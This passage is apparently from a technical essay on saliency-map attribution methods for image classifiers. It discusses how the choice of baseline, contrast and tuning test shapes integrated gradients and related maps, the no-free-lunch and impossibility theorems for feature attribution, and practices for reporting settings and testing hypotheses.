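Shih and colleagues also tested the idea on images made by pasting objects onto scenes, with each combination of object and scene as a class. If two classes share the object but have different scenes, the attribution should fall on the scene. The table gives the average absolute score per pixel in the shared part divided by the average in the part that differs, so a lower ratio is better.

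| Baseline for integrated gradients | Object differs | Scene differs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the target class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random training images of the target class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

GANMEX does best in both columns, but its score of 1.027 is still poor. If the generator had changed only the scene, the object would have matched the baseline and scored zero. The generator must have altered the object about as much as the scene, at least in ways that affected the output.

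A nearby baseline can also miss a feature the classifier depends on, even when the generator works perfectly. Suppose a classifier recognizes a cabbage butterfly only if both the insect and a leaf are present, and the generator turns the insect into another species but leaves the leaf alone. The leaf scores zero, however much the classifier depends on it. That score is correct if the question is why the classifier chose this species rather than the other, but it would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether leaves matter. Shih and colleagues' evidence from apples and oranges raises a similar worry. They prefer their maps partly because these attribute little to the background, on the assumption that a reasonable classifier would use the colour of the fruit.

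Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, apply the same idea to pathology slides. The slides are so large that software cuts them into patches and converts each patch into a list of features before a classifier combines them. For a slide with a tumour, their baseline consists of patches from tumour-free slides. They rejected a list of zeros because it may be out of distribution, and the dataset average because it is biased towards the most common class.

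They also changed what the map explains, from one class score to the squared distance $\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2$ between all the class scores (before the softmax) of the slide and those of the baseline. The attributions sum to this distance. For a linear classifier, let $d_{ic}$ be the change in the score of class $c$ due to feature $i$, and $D_c=\sum_i d_{ic}$ the total change. Feature $i$ then receives $\sum_c d_{ic}D_c$, which is positive if the feature moved the class scores in broadly the same direction as the total change, whatever that direction was. The map therefore shows what moved the scores away from those of healthy tissue, which is close but not identical to what made the model favour tumour over healthy.

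On breast cancer slides with one of the two classifiers tested, the new method scored 0.950 on a measure of how soon the predicted label becomes correct as the highest-ranked patches replace healthy ones. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.891, about the same as the plain gradient, which uses no baseline and scored 0.893. Every method that needed a baseline got the same tumour-free patches, so these scores can't show that such patches make a better baseline than zeros or the average. The test also starts from healthy patches, so it uses the same contrast as the new method.

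### Users with no contrast in mind

A pathologist deciding between two tumour types has a contrast in mind, but many users don't. Someone auditing an ImageNet classifier's "boat" label could contrast boats with any of 999 other classes and would get a different map each time. Averaging the maps requires a choice of weights. With equal weights, over a hundred of the comparisons would be with dog breeds, while weighting by predicted probability would mostly compare boats with other vessels. Shih and colleagues leave open how, with more than two classes, to extend their method to the question "why this class rather than all the others".

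A user who doesn't specify a contrast still gets one from the baseline. With a black baseline, the map explains why the classifier's output for the image differs from its output for a black image, which hardly anyone wants to know. This is a good reason to think about the contrast, but it doesn't determine which one to use.

Auditors often want to compare inputs rather than classes, for example a scan with a marker and the same scan without it. The matching baseline is then a copy of the scan with the marker edited out, and integrated gradients puts all the attribution on the marker because nothing else differs. The attributions sum to the change in the class score, which the auditor could have found by running the classifier on both scans. For a question this precise, the map adds little beyond showing how that change is divided among the marker's pixels.

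The user's question can narrow down other settings too. Someone interested in brightness changes of about 10 per cent has a reason to choose SmoothGrad noise of about that size. But few users could say whether they mean 5 per cent or 10. In the earlier sine example, that difference would change which of the two pixels ranked higher, because their order switched at 6 per cent.

### Tuning a setting on a faithfulness score

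Choosing the setting with the best test score seems more objective, since it requires neither an extra axiom nor a precise question. The trouble is that the test has settings of its own. For FORGrad, the spatial filter of Muzellec and colleagues, the tuned setting is the cut-off $c$ above which it removes detail. If $\varphi_c$ is the filtered map and $F_b$ is insertion minus deletion with fill value $b$, the chosen cut-off is

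$$c^*(b)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[F_b(x,\varphi_c(x))\big].$$

The score depends on the fill value $b$, although their formula doesn't show it. The user must now choose a fill value instead of a cut-off.

Muzellec and colleagues evaluate the cut-off on new photographs, which guards against choosing one that happens to suit the tuning set, but a bias in the score would be the same in both sets. SmoothGrad's gain from filtering mostly disappeared when the fill was noise instead of zeros. They also found that the best cut-off differs between networks of the ResNet family, and between attribution methods on the same network. These differences might reflect how much of each gradient is noise, or only how each combination of network and method responds to a score that favours a certain smoothness.

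They offer some separate support from a stability measure that they did not use for tuning, though stability is weak evidence of accuracy. It measures how much a map changes when noise is added to the image, so lower values are better. Filtering improved it from 0.67 to 0.53 for the plain gradient but worsened it from 0.72 to 0.76 for integrated gradients.

If the model is linear, tuning the baseline of integrated gradients on a deletion test is completely circular, because the best-scoring baseline is the value the test uses to replace deleted inputs. Muzellec and colleagues suspect that occlusion does well on deletion tests because it resembles them. A cut-off tuned on such a test is open to the same suspicion. A score is a better reason for a setting if the test doesn't depend on the disputed choice. For example, if experimenters know from the training data that a network must use a certain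 watermark, they can test whether the map highlights it.

### Different neighbourhoods, different best maps

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, help to explain why the choice of test has so much influence. They show that eight common methods all approximate the classifier $f$ by a simpler model $g$, usually a linear one, on altered copies of the image $x_0$:

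$$g^*=\arg\min_g\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Z}\;\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi).$$

The distribution $Z$ determines the alterations $\xi$, and so the neighbourhood in which $g$ should resemble $f$. The loss $\ell$ measures how far apart $g$ and $f$ are. Six of the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Altered copies | What the linear model should match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Image plus Gaussian noise | Slope |
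| Plain gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to zero | Slope |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Image darkened by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Slope |
| Gradient times input | The same, with factors close to 1 | Slope |
| LIME | Random sets of regions blanked | Output |
| Occlusion | One region at a time | Output |

Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation don't fit this scheme, so it offers no guidance on Grad-CAM's layer or grid.

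A function of one pixel shows how the best linear approximation depends on the size of the neighbourhood. An example is $f(x)=x-0.1\sin(10\pi x)$ between 0 and 1, at the point $x=1$. Very close to that point, the best line is the tangent, with a slope of $1-\pi\approx-2.1$. Over the whole range, the best line is $y=x$, which is never wrong by more than 0.1. The tangent gives 3.1 at $x=0$, where the function is 0. But the line $y=x$ gets small changes near $x=1$ wrong. Lowering the input from 1 to 0.95 raises the output from 1 to 1.05, while on the line it would fall to 0.95.

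Han and colleagues turn this into a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs, which is 0.1 in the example. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least $d$. This is because every linear model has an error of at least $d$ at some input, by the definition of $d$, so it is enough to choose a neighbourhood that contains that input.

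The theorem rules out a single explanation that is best for every neighbourhood, unless the model is itself linear. Some methods can still be better than others, because the neighbourhood where a method does badly may consist of images that nobody cares about. Once a user names a neighbourhood and a loss, there is a best explanation for that choice.

Han and colleagues tested maps for a network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics, and found that the best methods depended on how they changed the features. LIME, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when they set features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added random noise.

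To choose between methods, Han and colleagues propose the principle that an explanation should recover the model when the model is linear. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights $w_i$, while integrated gradients from zero and the methods that blank regions return $w_ix_i$. For continuous inputs such as pixels, the paper therefore recommends the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, or integrated gradients without the final multiplication by the input. But someone who wants to know how much a pixel added to the output needs $w_ix_i$, so the principle doesn't settle the choice. It also can't select a noise level, since SmoothGrad recovers a linear model at every one.

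### What a complete attribution cannot show

The same function illustrates a stronger negative result. For a function of one variable, integrated gradients returns the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, so the function's shape between those points doesn't affect the attribution. The table uses a baseline of 0 and an input of 1.

| Function | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|
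| $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x-0.1\sin(10\pi x)$ | 1 | −2.1 |
| $-0.1\sin(10\pi x)$ | 0 | −3.1 |

The first two functions have the same attribution but respond in opposite directions to a small change. The third has zero attribution but the steepest slope.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can happen at any image. They imagine a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the image, for example that raising a pixel raises the output, or that it lowers it. They measure the user's success by specificity and sensitivity, the probabilities of a correct decision under each hypothesis. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

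$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

A coin toss already achieves a sum of 1, so the attribution gives no guaranteed advantage.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The method is complete. It is also linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input gets the score it would get alone.
- The pixel can vary continuously around its current value, and at least some of the baseline distribution lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
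- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues note that neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the image fixed and alters the function farther away, around the baseline, to give the attribution any chosen value. Two models with opposite behaviour near the image can therefore receive the same score. Changing the baseline doesn't avoid the problem, since one can alter the function around the new baseline instead.

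The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. You can always use it to determine whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a pixel, but it can fail for larger changes, as it does for the sine function.

A worst case over all possible models might not reflect how trained models behave, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For models of the form $ax^n-x$ with a random $a$, they state that the attribution at $x=1$ has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. This result seems to require a baseline distribution that averages about zero. But with $n=2$, the printed condition also allows a single baseline at 0.77, for which the sign would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time.

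Their experiments are more informative. They trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), then tried to infer from the maps whether raising a pixel's value raises the output and whether the output is unusually sensitive to that pixel. For changes of up to 10 per cent of the pixel's range, SHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. Single pixels are a harsh test, since one pixel rarely affects a prediction much and few users would ask about just one. The theorem also covers groups of pixels, but these experiments don't show how well the methods would do on a whole watermark.

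Bilodeau and colleagues compared two baselines for integrated gradients, all zeros and the lowest value of each feature. The zero baseline generally did worse, but they see no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

Such knowledge could be a guarantee about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes that an explanation of a single prediction gives no definite information about a model unless one assumes that the model is simple or that the explanation changes little for nearby inputs. A map would then have to come with a statement of how far from the image it remains valid.

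The theorem also leaves direct questions untouched. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of change in a pixel, and we want to know whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ anywhere in a range of width $\delta$. If it does, the output must differ from its original value over a stretch at least $\varepsilon/L$ wide. A random trial value lands there with a probability of at least $\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, so $n$ trials detect the change with a probability of at least

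$$1-\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n .$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, eleven trials are enough for 91 per cent. If the output never changes, false alarms never occur. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a result of this kind and calculate that varying ten pixels together would take roughly 20,000 model runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels and also rises with $L$, which can be large for ordinary image classifiers.

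### Averaging, sweeping and reporting

Since no setting is right for every purpose, a user might average over several. In the earlier model of a bright pixel next to a dark one, a black baseline credits only the bright pixel and a white baseline credits only the dark one. Averaging the two gives each pixel ½, which shows that both matter. But the average is not an answer to either of the original questions, and the user still has to decide which baselines to include and how to weight them. Scores with opposite signs can also cancel.

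Showing all the maps avoids this cancellation but replaces a single picture with many. Four baselines, five noise levels and three image sizes already make 60 maps per photograph. The maps are easier to read if researchers use them to test a claim, such as "the leaf scores higher than the insect", and report the settings under which it holds. Agreement across the maps shows only that the result doesn't depend on which of the tested settings is used. In the sine example, baselines of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 all give the input a positive attribution, although increasing the input slightly from 1 lowers the output.

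The least demanding practice is to state the settings. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item reporting checklist. It builds on five choices:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which reference the method compares the image with
- which path it follows between the two
- which altered copies count as local
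- which quantity the method conserves as it passes scores back through the network

On one view, a map's dependence on its baseline is a fault only if the researcher doesn't name the baseline or presents the map as the only correct one.

The survey also describes how to investigate two maps that disagree. One should check that both explain the same output at the same level of detail, compare their baselines and definitions of absence, and measure each method's sampling error against a run with more computation. One should report a real disagreement only if all of these match. The survey cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. These checks would probably explain some of that disagreement.

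Disclosing a setting makes the result reproducible even if the setting is unsuitable. For example, a map made with a black baseline still misses a black marker when the caption correctly states the baseline. The five choices also leave out image size, the map grid and the conversion of scores into colours, all of which can change the picture a great deal. Sarpong and Commey also say that a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images. This is hard to reconcile with their view that different baselines answer different questions, unless they mean that almost nobody would ask the question that a zero baseline answers.

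### Testing a named hypothesis

An auditor who suspects that a butterfly classifier relies on background leaves can test this without a saliency map. She pastes the butterfly onto bark, sand and several other leaves, and runs the classifier on each image. If the butterfly score drops with bark and sand but not with the other leaves, the classifier probably relies on leaves. The other leaves are a control, because pasting creates visible seams that could themselves lower the score.

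This test also involves choices, but anyone can look at the new backgrounds and object to them, which is much harder to do with a noise level. The result applies to the backgrounds she tried. The test can also miss a redundant cue, such as a leaf when the classifier could use a flower in the same picture equally well, unless she replaces both.

She can test only the cues that occur to her. Attribution maps can help her find others, and for this purpose it matters less that no setting is the right one. A region that stands out with only one baseline is still worth testing, since a false lead only means editing a few extra photographs.
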